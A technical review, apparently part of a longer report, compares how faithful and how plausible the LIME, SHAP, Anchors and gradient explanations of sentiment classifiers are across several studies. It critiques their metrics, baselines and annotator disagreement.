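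Randomly chosen words would have a precision of about 0.15 against the union, however many were chosen, because people marked about 15% of the words. Against the intersection, it would be about 0.04. Because so few words were marked, a ten-word list with a precision of 0.28 would be close to the best possible, while a one-word anchor with the same precision would be wrong in nearly three sentences out of four. Without a random baseline or the average length of each method's explanations, precision doesn't show which method was better at finding the marked words.

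Short anchors would also explain the higher variability. A one-word anchor has a precision of either 0 or 1, whereas the precision of a longer list can fall between them. Chance adds to the variability because the software often has several precise rules to pick from.

Short rules can't explain a lead in recall for Anchors, because adding words to an explanation can only raise recall. With an average of 3.1 marked words, a typical one-word anchor can reach a recall of only about 0.32, while a ten-word list could contain every marked word. If Anchors had the highest recall too, either its rules were fairly long or LIME and SHAP missed most of what people marked. El Zini and colleagues say only that Anchors "consistently achieves higher scores", without separating the measures. They can't mean this literally for fallout, where a higher score is worse.

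A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of words. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, did this for LIME and SHAP on SST-2, cutting each ranking to three words, the average length of the rationales. LIME had a token F1 of 0.347 and SHAP 0.330, both with a margin of error of 0.033, so they are effectively tied. Random selection scored 0.258. With the number of words fixed, neither method was far above chance. Mihaila didn't test Anchors, but a comparison could include it by cutting LIME's ranking for each sentence to the length of that sentence's anchor.

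With a fixed cut-off of three words, an explanation can't score more than 0.5 on token F1 for a sentence where people marked only one word, even if it ranks that word first.

In Mihaila's comparison, a small network that takes BERT's attention weights as input had the highest agreement score, 0.398. Mihaila had trained it to reproduce rationales marked by people or by a language model for two other tasks, detecting hate speech and detecting ungrammatical sentences. The training did not check whether the chosen words influenced BERT's label, so a method can raise its agreement score by learning which words people tend to mark.

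### Weights on different scales

El Zini and colleagues also computed versions of their measures that take the weights of the words into account:

$$\text{precision}_w = \frac{|L \cap E|_W}{|E|_W}, \qquad \text{recall}_w = \frac{|L \cap E|_W}{|L|}, \qquad \text{fallout}_w = \frac{|(S \setminus L) \cap E|_W}{|S \setminus L|}$$

Here $|\cdot|_W$ is the total weight of the words in a set. They report that Anchors' lead was even larger on these measures and conclude that it is more confident in its explanations.

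The scale of a method's weights affects weighted recall, which divides a sum of weights by the number of marked words, but not weighted precision, which divides weights by weights. In the toy example, LIME gives "brilliant" and "moving" 0.5 each, so its weighted recall is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, even though it found both marked words. The anchor {brilliant} contains only one of them but also gets 0.5 if each word in an anchor has a weight of 1.

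El Zini and colleagues probably gave each word in an anchor a weight of 1, but this is an inference. An anchor has no weights for single words, and they report a confidence of about 1 for the rules. If they used that figure, SHAP was at a severe disadvantage. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a probability of 0.93 and an empty text 0.50. SHAP's scores always add up to this difference, here 0.43. If people marked three words and none of the scores is negative, SHAP's weighted recall can't exceed 0.43/3, or about 0.14, even if those three words get all the credit. An anchor with the same three words would get 1.

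The same scale puts Anchors at a disadvantage in weighted fallout, where a wrong word counts ten times as much against an anchor as against LIME if LIME gives that word a weight of 0.1. But one would expect the units alone to give Anchors a larger lead on weighted recall, so that lead doesn't show which method found more of the marked words. Dividing each method's weights by its largest weight would remove most of the problem.

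Negative weights cause a different problem. If LIME gives "moving" a weight of 0.4 and "long" a weight of −0.1, and people marked only "moving", the weighted precision is 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, although a share can't exceed 1. El Zini and colleagues may have dropped the negative weights or ignored their signs, but the paper doesn't mention either.

### When the classifier gets the sentence wrong

Annotators mark the words that support the true label, while an explanation gives the reasons for the classifier's label. When the classifier is wrong, a faithful explanation should disagree with the human rationale, the words the annotators marked. *UNIREX* (2021), which presents a way to train models that select their own explanations, calls comparisons with human rationales noisy for this reason.

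Mihaila avoided this problem by evaluating only the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Atanasova and colleagues had each method explain the true label, even where the classifier had chosen another one. That makes the comparison consistent, but for those texts it no longer evaluates an explanation of what the classifier did. El Zini and colleagues don't say how they handled the classifier's mistakes.

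The classifier's mistakes don't always lower the score. A classifier might overlook the negations in "none of this is very original, and it isn't particularly funny" and label the sentence positive because of "original" and "funny". An explanation that lists these two words is faithful to the error. It also has a precision of 1, because both words are in the union of the words the annotators marked. The annotators marked them as part of "none of this is very original" and "isn't particularly funny", while the classifier treated them as praise, but the measures compare only the words themselves.

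### When the annotators disagree

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any explanation can score. If exactly two people annotated each sentence in the 2022 study, the averages in the table imply that each marked about two words and that they had 0.9 of them in common. An explanation that copied one annotator's list would then have a token F1 of about 0.45 against the other annotator's list, 0.62 against the intersection of the two lists and 0.78 against their union. These figures treat the averages as one typical sentence, and they would change if more than two people had annotated each sentence. Even so, a score of 0.5 on this data might be about as good as a person's.

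DeYoung and colleagues report more agreement for film reviews. Two people annotated each review, and their token F1 against the majority vote averaged 0.80. This score overstates their agreement. With two people, a word presumably needs both votes for a majority, so nearly every majority word is also one that each person marked, and recall is 0.99 almost by definition. The precision of 0.69 is more informative. The comparable precision for the 2022 data, again assuming two annotators, is about 0.45. DeYoung and colleagues' annotators marked whole passages in long reviews, which may be easier to agree on than single words.

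The annotation procedure can also make people seem to agree more than they do. Mihaila reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 for SST-2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the two annotators were checking rationales that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already written for 195 sentences, and people who see the same suggestion will often both accept it. In the hate speech data that Muscato and colleagues used, alpha for the rationales was 0.49 for English posts with three annotators and 0.62 for Portuguese comments with two experts. Hate speech is probably more contentious than film reviews, so these values may not carry over to sentiment.

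Whether the annotators' lists are merged by union or intersection can decide which explanation scores higher. For one long sentence in the 2022 data, the union is {incredible, subtlety, acumen} and the intersection is {incredible, subtlety}. If an anchor consists of "incredible" and "subtlety", and LIME's top three words also include "acumen", LIME has a token F1 of 1 and the anchor 0.8 with the union. With the intersection, the scores are reversed. The union generally favors longer explanations because it makes the human lists longer. Anchors led with both in the 2022 study, which is the best evidence that its lead doesn't depend on how the lists were merged.

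El Zini and colleagues also observe that scores improved when they used the union. For precision this had to happen, because adding words to the human list can't reduce the number of matches. It matters more that the paper doesn't say whether the intersection averages include the 852 sentences in which the annotators had no word in common. If they do, every explanation with any words gets a precision of 0 on those sentences, and no method can average more than about 0.55. If they don't, the intersection scores cover only the 1,039 sentences that people found easiest to agree on.

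Muscato and colleagues looked at merging more systematically. They trained hate speech classifiers to focus on the words people had marked, combining the markings by majority vote, by union, or as "soft" rationales, which give each word a value between 0 and 1 according to how many annotators chose it. On the English posts, switching from majority vote to union raised one approach's IoU-F1 from 0.141 to 0.495 but lowered its AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.239. On the Portuguese comments, the same switch lowered both scores for a different approach, IoU-F1 from 0.716 to 0.321 and AUPRC from 0.831 to 0.763.

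Since the switch changed the training, these aren't simply two measurements of the same explanations, but they still show how much the verdict can depend on the measure. Across the roughly ten versions that Muscato and colleagues trained for the English posts, the correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01, so picking the most plausible model by one score would have revealed almost nothing about its rank on the other. For the Portuguese comments, the correlation was 0.35. Muscato and colleagues conclude that researchers should preserve the disagreement in soft rationales instead of forcing it into one correct list. That would be easy to adopt for LIME and SHAP, which already produce graded scores, but harder for Anchors, because an anchor either contains a word or doesn't.

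Asking people directly whether an explanation looks convincing is closer to the definition of plausibility than comparing it with the words they marked, but people disagree about that too. In *UNIREX*, five annotators rated how well explanations fitted the predicted sentiment, from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was only 0.16. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate 40 explanations of hate speech predictions and also found little agreement. For one explanation, two people gave a plausibility of 4 and the others gave 3, 2 and 1.

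Averaging over more people would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't settle whose judgement should count. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) collected rationales for SST-2 sentences from 156 people in six equal-sized demographic groups, about ten sentences per person. El Zini and colleagues relied on ten data scientists in their twenties, who probably knew which words a classifier tends to react to. The customers or managers who read such explanations at work might mark different words.

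## Do other sentiment studies rank the methods the same way?

Other sentiment studies don't rank the methods the same way. In the 2022 study, LIME did best on the keep-only test and Anchors did best on agreement with human rationales. Some later studies rank SHAP above LIME on one of these criteria, and an earlier one ranks gradient methods above both. Most of these studies don't include Anchors.

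### LIME against gradient methods

Atanasova and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and BERT on full-length film reviews and on tweets. They trained each network five times from different random starting values. They explained the predictions with LIME, Shapley sampling and several gradient methods. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from a fixed number of random combinations of words. The gradient method in the table below, input × gradient, multiplies the numbers that represent a word by the output's sensitivity to small changes in them.

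They measured plausibility by mean average precision against human rationales, where higher is better. For faithfulness, they masked the top-ranked 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and recorded how well the classifier performed each time. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better because masking the words that matter should make performance drop early.

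| Network and texts | Agreement: LIME | Agreement: Shapley | Agreement: gradient | Masking: LIME | Masking: Shapley | Masking: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.193 | 59.0 | 65.8 | 50.2 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.745 | 0.716 | 0.774 | 42.2 | 53.0 | 37.0 |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 49.2 |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.737 | 0.789 | 0.774 | 65.8 | 64.7 | 35.9 |
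| LSTM, film reviews | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.110 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 36.0 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.638 | 0.605 | 0.697 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 36.8 |

The gradient method scored best in all six masking comparisons and in four of the six comparisons of agreement with people. LIME and Shapley sampling are hard to rank against each other. LIME agreed better with people in four of six cases, sometimes only slightly, and the two methods' masking scores differ by about a point or less except with BERT. For BERT on film reviews, LIME's masking score had a standard deviation of 13.7 across the five training runs, so its 6.8-point lead means little. Its 10.8-point lead on tweets is more convincing.

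Random rankings had masking scores of 49.3 on film reviews and 56.5 on tweets. LIME and Shapley sampling did worse than that on film reviews with BERT, and on both collections with the convolutional network. The comparison is rough because Atanasova and colleagues give one random score per collection, not one per network. They suspect that the length of the film reviews, 835 words on average, hurt the explanations. Length can't be the whole reason, because with the convolutional network both methods also did worse than random on tweets, which average only about 20 words.

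Small technical choices also had large effects. A gradient method produces many numbers per word and then combines them into one score. The figures above use the length of the vector these numbers form. With BERT on tweets, using their average instead worsened the masking score from 37.0 to 55.5, about the same as for a random ranking.

Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared LIME with the same gradient method, input × gradient, on BERT and found LIME more faithful. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the classifier judges the opinion about one aspect of a product or service. "The food was wonderful but the waiter ignored us" is positive about the food and negative about the service. Wagner and Foster trained BERT twelve times on restaurant and laptop reviews. Each input was a question naming the aspect,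 followed by the sentence. They explained each prediction with both methods, using 10,000 altered copies for LIME.

For the removal and keep-only tests, they trained new classifiers on the masked sentences, as in ROAR. The table shows the percentage of correct labels when each method could choose a quarter of the words. The annotators had marked however many words expressed the opinion about the aspect.

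| Words chosen by | Only these words kept | These words masked |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 82.6 | 69.3 |
| Input × gradient | 79.3 | 75.1 |
| Random choice | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| Annotators | 90.1 | 78.1 |

The classifier was right 84.6% of the time with full sentences and 69.3% with every word masked. Masking the quarter of the words that LIME picked lowered accuracy as much as masking the whole sentence. The classifier did better with only the words the annotators picked than with the full sentence, and Wagner and Foster conclude that BERT doesn't make full use of the sentiment expressions. Part of the gain could be leakage, though, because the annotators knew which aspect to look for and left out opinions about other aspects, which made the classifier's task easier.

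The words LIME selected only partly matched the sentiment expressions. When Wagner and Foster selected the same share of words from every sentence, the F1 score for this match peaked only slightly above 60.6, the score for selecting every word. They excluded function words such as "the" from this comparison. When they chose the best number of words for each sentence in hindsight, the score rose to 84.2 for LIME and 81.1 for the gradient method. Choosing in hindsight would improve a random ranking too, but a fixed share clearly suits sentences badly when some contain a one-word opinion and others a long one.

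Some of the extra words named the aspect, such as "food" or "service", although LIME chose these less often than the gradient method did. The annotators had no reason to mark these words as opinions, but the classifier may well need them to find the right opinion, so an explanation that lists them can be faithful.

### Shapley values on very short texts

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, found Shapley values the most faithful on SST-2, with LIME close behind. They explained 152 predictions by BERT and 164 by RoBERTa. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency by replacing words with padding, a filler token, and also used log-odds, which tracks the fall in probability on a logarithmic scale. They show the SST-2 scores only in a plot, but give exact scores for sorting newsgroup posts by topic. Comprehensiveness on that task with BERT was 0.89 for Shapley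 values, 0.69 for LIME and 0.27 for input × gradient.

The SST-2 texts were short, averaging 7.4 words for BERT and 8.9 for RoBERTa. For a seven-word text, software can try all 128 combinations of kept and removed words and calculate the Shapley values exactly, which it can't do for a long review. This probably helped Shapley values here.

Lu and Ma measured plausibility using the large language model GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They gave it each text with its label and had it rank every word by its contribution. As a check, they compared GPT-4's rankings with those of one language-processing researcher on 83 of the BERT texts and 74 of the RoBERTa texts. The rank correlations were 0.71 and 0.77, where 1 means the same order. GPT-4 was therefore a fair substitute for this researcher, but one person's rankings can't show how much readers differ.

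Shapley values and LIME each shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4's top four. Much of this overlap could be due to chance, since four words picked at random would include about 54% of GPT-4's top four in a text of 7.4 words, and about 45% in one of 8.9 words. The full rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's, probably in part because a full ranking must also order unimportant words. For "something the true film buff will enjoy", GPT-4 sensibly put "enjoy" first, but whether "will" comes before "the" hardly matters.

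GPT-4's words also did about as well as LIME's in the faithfulness tests on SST-2, even though GPT-4 had no access to the classifier. In a seven-word text, a competent reader can often guess which word decides the label, so success on such texts is weak evidence that a method could find a shortcut in a longer review.

### LIME against SHAP on human agreement

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compares explanations of five transformers, from the small TinyBERT to the very large DeBERTa-xlarge, with experts' rankings of the important words. Three machine-learning experts annotated 100 IMDB reviews and 100 tweets. Higher scores mean better agreement between the explanations and the experts' rankings.

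| Classifier | IMDB: LIME | IMDB: SHAP | Tweets: LIME | Tweets: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| BERT-base | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| BERT-large | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| XLM-R large | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

LIME beat SHAP in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was BERT-base on tweets, where layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network's layers, beat both with 0.60.

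Mersha and colleagues call their score mean average precision, but it is stricter than the usual version. A word counts only if the method gives it the same rank as the experts did. In their example, the experts rank "fantastic", "fascinating", "absolutely", "delightful" and "movie", and the method swaps the last two. The strict rule gives a score of 0.6, whereas ordinary average precision would be 1 because the method found all five words.

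A score of 0.97 would therefore mean that LIME reproduced the experts' order almost perfectly on long reviews. That is hard to believe, given how often the annotators in the 2022 study marked different words in a single sentence. Mersha and colleagues report no agreement figure for the three experts with these results, so it isn't clear whether one expert could have scored 0.97 against another. They also ran no removal test, so their results don't show whether LIME's words drove the predictions. A companion paper, *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025), also reports consistently high scores for LIME, but it isn't independent confirmation because it used the same two datasets and the same five transformers.

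For BERT-base, Atanasova and colleagues found the reverse ranking on both kinds of text. Shapley sampling agreed better with human annotations than LIME did on film reviews, and LIME agreed better on tweets, even though both studies took their tweets from the same collection.

SHAP also agreed with human rationales more than LIME did in *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package for comparing explanation methods. As a demonstration, Dhaini and colleagues explained an XLM-RoBERTa classifier's predictions on the film reviews for which Zaidan and colleagues had gathered human rationales. The Partition version of SHAP scored highest of eight methods on all three plausibility measures. Its token F1 was 0.316, compared with 0.294 for LIME, and its AUPRC was 0.290, compared with 0.249. DeYoung and colleagues had measured an AUPRC of 0.259 for random scores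 on reviews from the same collection, so LIME may have done no better than chance.

LIME scored better than SHAP on three of the four faithfulness measures, but it is unclear which method was best overall. Dhaini and colleagues name DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a neutral input. They say it did especially well on the two "soft" measures, which partly hide words instead of deleting them. But in their results, a plain gradient method scored best on both soft measures, LIME scored best on the masking curve that Atanasova and colleagues used, and DeepLIFT scored best only on the fourth measure.

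### Chat models that score their own words

A chat model can label a review and list the words behind the label, without LIME or SHAP. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tested this with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. They asked for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a score between −1 and 1 for every word, with the label first in one version and the word scores first in the other. They then ran LIME on ChatGPT, treating its stated confidence as the classifier's output.

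Neither LIME's explanations nor ChatGPT's own were clearly more faithful. When ChatGPT gave the label before the word scores, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for both, and sufficiency was 0.20 for LIME and 0.22 for ChatGPT. When it gave the word scores first, its explanations were slightly better than LIME's on comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.17) and slightly worse on sufficiency (0.25 against 0.22). When Huang and colleagues scored only about the top fifth of the words, LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness in both versions (0.17 against 0.11 and 0.18 against 0.11).

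The two methods got similar scores even though they picked out quite different words. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tests may not be sensitive enough to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that every method they tried was mediocre. There is some evidence for the first explanation. Removing a single word often left ChatGPT's stated confidence unchanged, and ChatGPT used only about three to six different word scores per sentence, though the sentences averaged 18 words.

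LIME was also at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues used an average of 183 altered copies per sentence instead of the software's default of 5,000. Each copy required a request to ChatGPT, and one explanation still took about 20 minutes. ChatGPT was also less accurate when asked to explain its answers. Its accuracy was 92% when it gave only a label and a confidence, 88% when it explained afterwards and 85% when it explained first.

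Three later studies use LIME or SHAP mostly as a standard for judging language models, so they add little to the comparison between the two. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) checks whether the words that drive a model's answer also drive its explanation. It applies a LIME-based measure to tens of thousands of examples, while an earlier SHAP-based measure handled only about 100. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares language models' own explanations with SHAP values on financial tables. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) uses deletion tests to compare language models' rankings of sentences in teaching transcripts with SHAP's rankings.

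### The rankings side by side

The table lists the methods from best to worst and uses "SHAP" for every version of Shapley values. A dash means the study didn't test that criterion.

| Study | Texts and classifier | Agreement with people | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Zini and colleagues | film-review sentences, eight networks | Anchors first | LIME, SHAP, Anchors |
| Hase and colleagues | short SST-2 texts | – | LIME, Anchors |
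| Mihaila | SST-2, BERT | LIME and SHAP tied | – |
| Atanasova and colleagues | film reviews, BERT | gradient, SHAP, LIME | no clear winner |
| Atanasova and colleagues | tweets, BERT | gradient, LIME, SHAP | gradient, LIME, SHAP |
| Wagner and Foster | aspect-based, BERT | LIME, gradient (at the best length) | LIME, gradient |
| Lu and Ma | SST-2, BERT and RoBERTa | SHAP and LIME similar (GPT-4 as judge) | SHAP, LIME, gradient |
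| Mersha and colleagues | IMDB, five transformers | LIME, SHAP | – |
| Mersha and colleagues | tweets, five transformers | LIME, SHAP (reversed for BERT-base) | – |
| Dhaini and colleagues | film reviews, XLM-RoBERTa | SHAP, LIME | LIME, SHAP on three of four measures |
| Huang and colleagues | film-review sentences, ChatGPT | – | LIME and ChatGPT's own scores tied |

Some of the conflicts arise because "SHAP" covers several methods. Atanasova and colleagues sampled combinations of words, Dhaini and colleagues used the Partition explainer, and Mersha and colleagues don't name their version. Dhaini and colleagues also tested a newer variant that takes interactions between words into account. Its AUPRC was 0.248, about the same as LIME's and below Partition SHAP's 0.290. Partition SHAP may have had an advantage on these reviews because it groups neighbouring words and the annotators had marked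 whole phrases.

Explanation length matters at least as much as the choice of method. Wagner and Foster found LIME 3.3 points ahead of the gradient method on the keep-only test when each could keep a quarter of the words. With three quarters, the gradient method was ahead by 0.4 points, which is within the noise. Choosing the length separately for each sentence raised LIME's score for agreement with people by over 20 points, while the gap between the two methods on that score was only 3 points.

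The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking within one study. Dhaini and colleagues found that SHAP beat LIME on soft comprehensiveness (0.118 against 0.089, higher is better) but lost clearly on soft sufficiency (0.047 against 0.002, lower is better). Retraining may explain a similar reversal between two other studies. Atanasova and colleagues masked words without retraining the classifier and found gradients ahead of LIME, whereas Wagner and Foster retrained it and found LIME ahead. As with ROAR, the retrained classifier may rely on different words from the original.

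Text length may explain why Shapley values did so well for Lu and Ma, but Shapley sampling also beat LIME on agreement for BERT on long film reviews, where the values are hardest to estimate.

The classifier is the remaining possible explanation. On the same 100 tweets, LIME's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.47 for BERT-base to 0.91 for DeBERTa-xlarge, a much larger difference than the one between LIME and SHAP on any one of these classifiers. LIME may describe the larger model better, or the larger model may rely more on the words that people consider important, but we can't tell which without a removal test.

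Few of these studies tested Anchors. Atanasova, Wagner, Lu, Mersha, Dhaini, Huang and their co-authors all left it out, and many of their measures need a ranking of the words, which Anchors doesn't give. Schoenegger and colleagues included it, but for detectors of machine-written text. Among the sentiment studies in the table, only the one by Hase and colleagues also tested Anchors, and its results support the 2022 finding that Anchors scores lower than LIME on faithfulness. None of the other studies checked whether Anchors agrees best with people, so that result still rests on one set of sentences and ten annotators.

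## Why can an explanation pass one test and fail the other?

An explanation can be both plausible and faithful only if the words people marked are largely the words the classifier used. These sets of words can differ because the classifier learned a shortcut, because the text contains more evidence than the classifier needs, or because annotators stop once they have marked enough to make their point. Sometimes the words match but one of the scores is wrong.

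### The classifier uses words that people would reject

In the LIME paper's newsgroup example, Ribeiro and colleagues found that "Posting", "Host" and "Re" helped a classifier separate atheism from Christianity. An annotator looking for evidence of atheism would skip all three, so the explanation would have a precision and recall of 0. But it would probably do well on the removal test, since deleting words that the classifier relies on should change its output.

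A strange list of words from LIME is worth taking seriously, because the classifier may really have used those words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words to classify any review of a book or DVD. LIME's ten-word lists contained over 90% of the words these classifiers used, though neural networks may be harder to explain.

Removing many of the misleading words by hand lowered the newsgroup classifier's accuracy on held-out posts from 94.0% to 88.6% but improved its performance on web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people with no training in machine learning to read LIME's explanations and mark words for deletion. After three rounds with different people, each classifier had lost about 200 words on average and did much better on the web pages. These people found the explanations implausible, and the remedy was to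 change the classifier. Explanations that listed "God" instead of "Posting" would have seemed more plausible to them but hidden the classifier's fault.

In 2022, El Zini and colleagues used all three methods to explain the same eight classifiers. Shortcuts could therefore explain why Anchors agreed most with humans only if Anchors missed some shortcuts that LIME found. Their study didn't test whether it did.

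### The text has more evidence than the classifier needs

Suppose a logistic regression assigns a coefficient of 3 to each of the words "brilliant", "moving" and "funny", and 0 to every other word. For the text "brilliant, moving and funny", the sum is 9 and the predicted probability that the text is positive is 0.9999. The table shows what happens if an explanation lists one, two or all three of these words.

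| Words listed | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| two | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| three | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |

If an annotator marks only "brilliant", the explanation {brilliant} matches the annotation perfectly. It also does well on the keep-only test, but removing the word lowers the probability by only 0.002. The explanation with all three words has the best comprehensiveness but a precision of only 1/3, because the annotator marked just one of them.

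*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, by Carton, Rathore and Tan, includes a real example of an abusive Wikipedia comment that contained two personal attacks. The human rationale marked only one of them. The marked words alone were enough for the classifier to detect an attack, but deleting them lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the other attack was still there.

Carton and colleagues looked for this kind of redundancy by moving random words from the human rationale back into the rest of the text. In the example above, if the rationale starts with all three words, moving one out barely affects sufficiency (0 to 0.002) but cuts comprehensiveness from 0.500 to 0.047. They found this pattern, in which sufficiency worsened slowly and comprehensiveness worsened quickly, for SST, Wikipedia comments and especially film reviews. A text like "not bad" shows the opposite pattern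 if the classifier needs both words, because moving "not" out ruins sufficiency but leaves comprehensiveness unchanged. This was more typical of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence contradicts another.

Redundancy probably contributed to the split result of 2022. When a text contains several positive words, annotators and Anchors can both stop after one or two, while LIME may list them all.

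### People leave out what a reader can fill in

Carton and colleagues treated human rationales as explanations of a classifier and ran the removal and keep-only tests on them. They used six datasets and four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. The human rationales often scored badly. RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier, but in five of the six datasets, sufficiency was worse with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest. Comprehensiveness with RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5.

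One example is the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The source text names the album in one sentence and gives the date in the next, which begins with "It". The human rationale leaves out the album's title in the source text. A person who has read both sentences knows what "It" refers to, but when the classifier received only the words in the rationale, the probability of its original answer fell by 0.995.

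Incomplete marking can't be the whole explanation, though. Nobody had told the film-review annotators to mark everything, and they marked only 11% of the words, yet their rationales had the second-highest comprehensiveness of the six datasets. Carton and colleagues derived the SST rationales, which cover 35% of the words, from people's sentiment ratings of every phrase, so these rationales should contain all the strong evidence. But RoBERTa was less accurate with these words alone than with the full text, so some of the words that people consider neutral must have helped it.

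*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) examines what the sufficiency of a human rationale means, using four language models and six datasets, including SST. In one SST example, a model gave the positive label a higher probability when it saw only the marked words, "the greatest family-oriented", than when it saw the full text, so the rest of the text lowered the label's probability.

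Kamp and colleagues found that BERT and GPT-Neo tended to be right less often on texts whose rationales had good (low) sufficiency scores, the opposite of what they expected. For the other two models they found little or no relation. They conclude that the score reflects the effect of the surrounding words and is a poor measure of how strong the rationale is. This follows from the definition. If a classifier gives both the full text and the marked words a probability of 0.55, sufficiency is a perfect 0, although the marked words hardly favour the label. If it gives the full text 0.95 and the marked words 0.80, sufficiency is a worse 0.15, although the marked words are much stronger evidence.

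The link with correct predictions may partly result from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues appear to use the probability of the true label. In a task with two labels, this probability is below 0.5 whenever the model is wrong, so the score can't exceed 0.5 for a wrong prediction but can approach 1 for a correct one. They ran this part of the analysis on hate speech, argument detection and grammar tasks, not on SST.

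### Either score can be wrong

An explanation can score high on agreement with human annotators by accident, for example when a classifier ignores the negations in a bad review and counts "original" and "funny" as positive. Faithfulness scores are also flawed. In an example from Carton and colleagues, annotators marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one". The classifier predicts "no attack" by default, so an empty rationale gets a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.029 and a comprehensiveness of 0.

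They also count the following case as a failure of the metric. In one sentence a man "sits" on a couch, and in the other he is "laying" down. Annotators marked these two words as the contradiction. Removing them lowered the classifier's probability by 0.999, but keeping only them lowered it by 0.998. People would find the two words sufficient, but the classifier had apparently not learned that they contradict each other. However, the score seems right as a measure of what this classifier needed, and it would be a mistake to expect the classifier to read like a person.

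The faithfulness measures can also give conflicting results. Suppose a classifier gives "charming, never dull" a 0.95 probability of being positive and scores shorter versions as follows.

| Explanation | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {charming} | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| {never} | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The explanation that highlights "charming" scores better on sufficiency because the word is good evidence on its own, but the one that highlights "never" scores better on comprehensiveness because removing that word makes "dull" count against the film. Someone who reported only one score could make either explanation look more faithful, depending on which score they chose.

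Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of weights, $I$ is a random change to the input $x$, and $s$ is the classifier's score for the class it predicted. The measure compares the change in score that the weights predict with the actual change, and lower is better. It closely resembles the error that LIME minimises when it fits its linear model, which would give LIME an advantage. The measure cannot be applied to anchors because they have no weights.

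Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single one of these measures is correct, because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation is meant to show about the model. A list of words might be meant to show that the words were enough for the label, that the label depended on them, or how much each word contributed. They want evaluators to justify their choice of measure by how the explanation will be used. That choice is fairly clear for an anchor, because its rule is meant to show only that the words are enough. Their proof shows that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do on real reviews.

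### Why human agreement is no evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations. They say people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to compare with. They also object to using the correct answers that people provide, because an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and human answers bias the evaluation towards what the model should have done.

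An explanation system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the explanation looked sensible, so they would make better decisions with this system. Yet none of its explanations would reflect what the model used to make its predictions.

A classifier written by hand, like the "not bad" rule, is only an apparent exception. People can check an explanation against the rule, but they are then comparing it with known facts about the classifier, so it doesn't matter whether the words seem reasonable to them.

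A convincing but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because it gives the reader no reason to investigate. If a manager sees "Spielberg" given as the reason for a positive label, she will probably question the classifier, and if the explanation turns out to be wrong, she has only lost some time. If she sees "moving" instead, she will accept it, and a classifier that actually relies on Spielberg's name will keep doing so. The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example faces the same problem with a defendant's future at stake. Expertise may not prevent this, as Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2019 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily.

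### The case for expecting agreement

Even if agreement can't prove faithfulness, the two could still usually occur together. A sentiment classifier that is right about nearly all new reviews must use something that distinguishes praise from complaint. In a short review, it has little to use except words like "brilliant" and "tedious", which people also mark. A faithful explanation of such a classifier should therefore usually look sensible.

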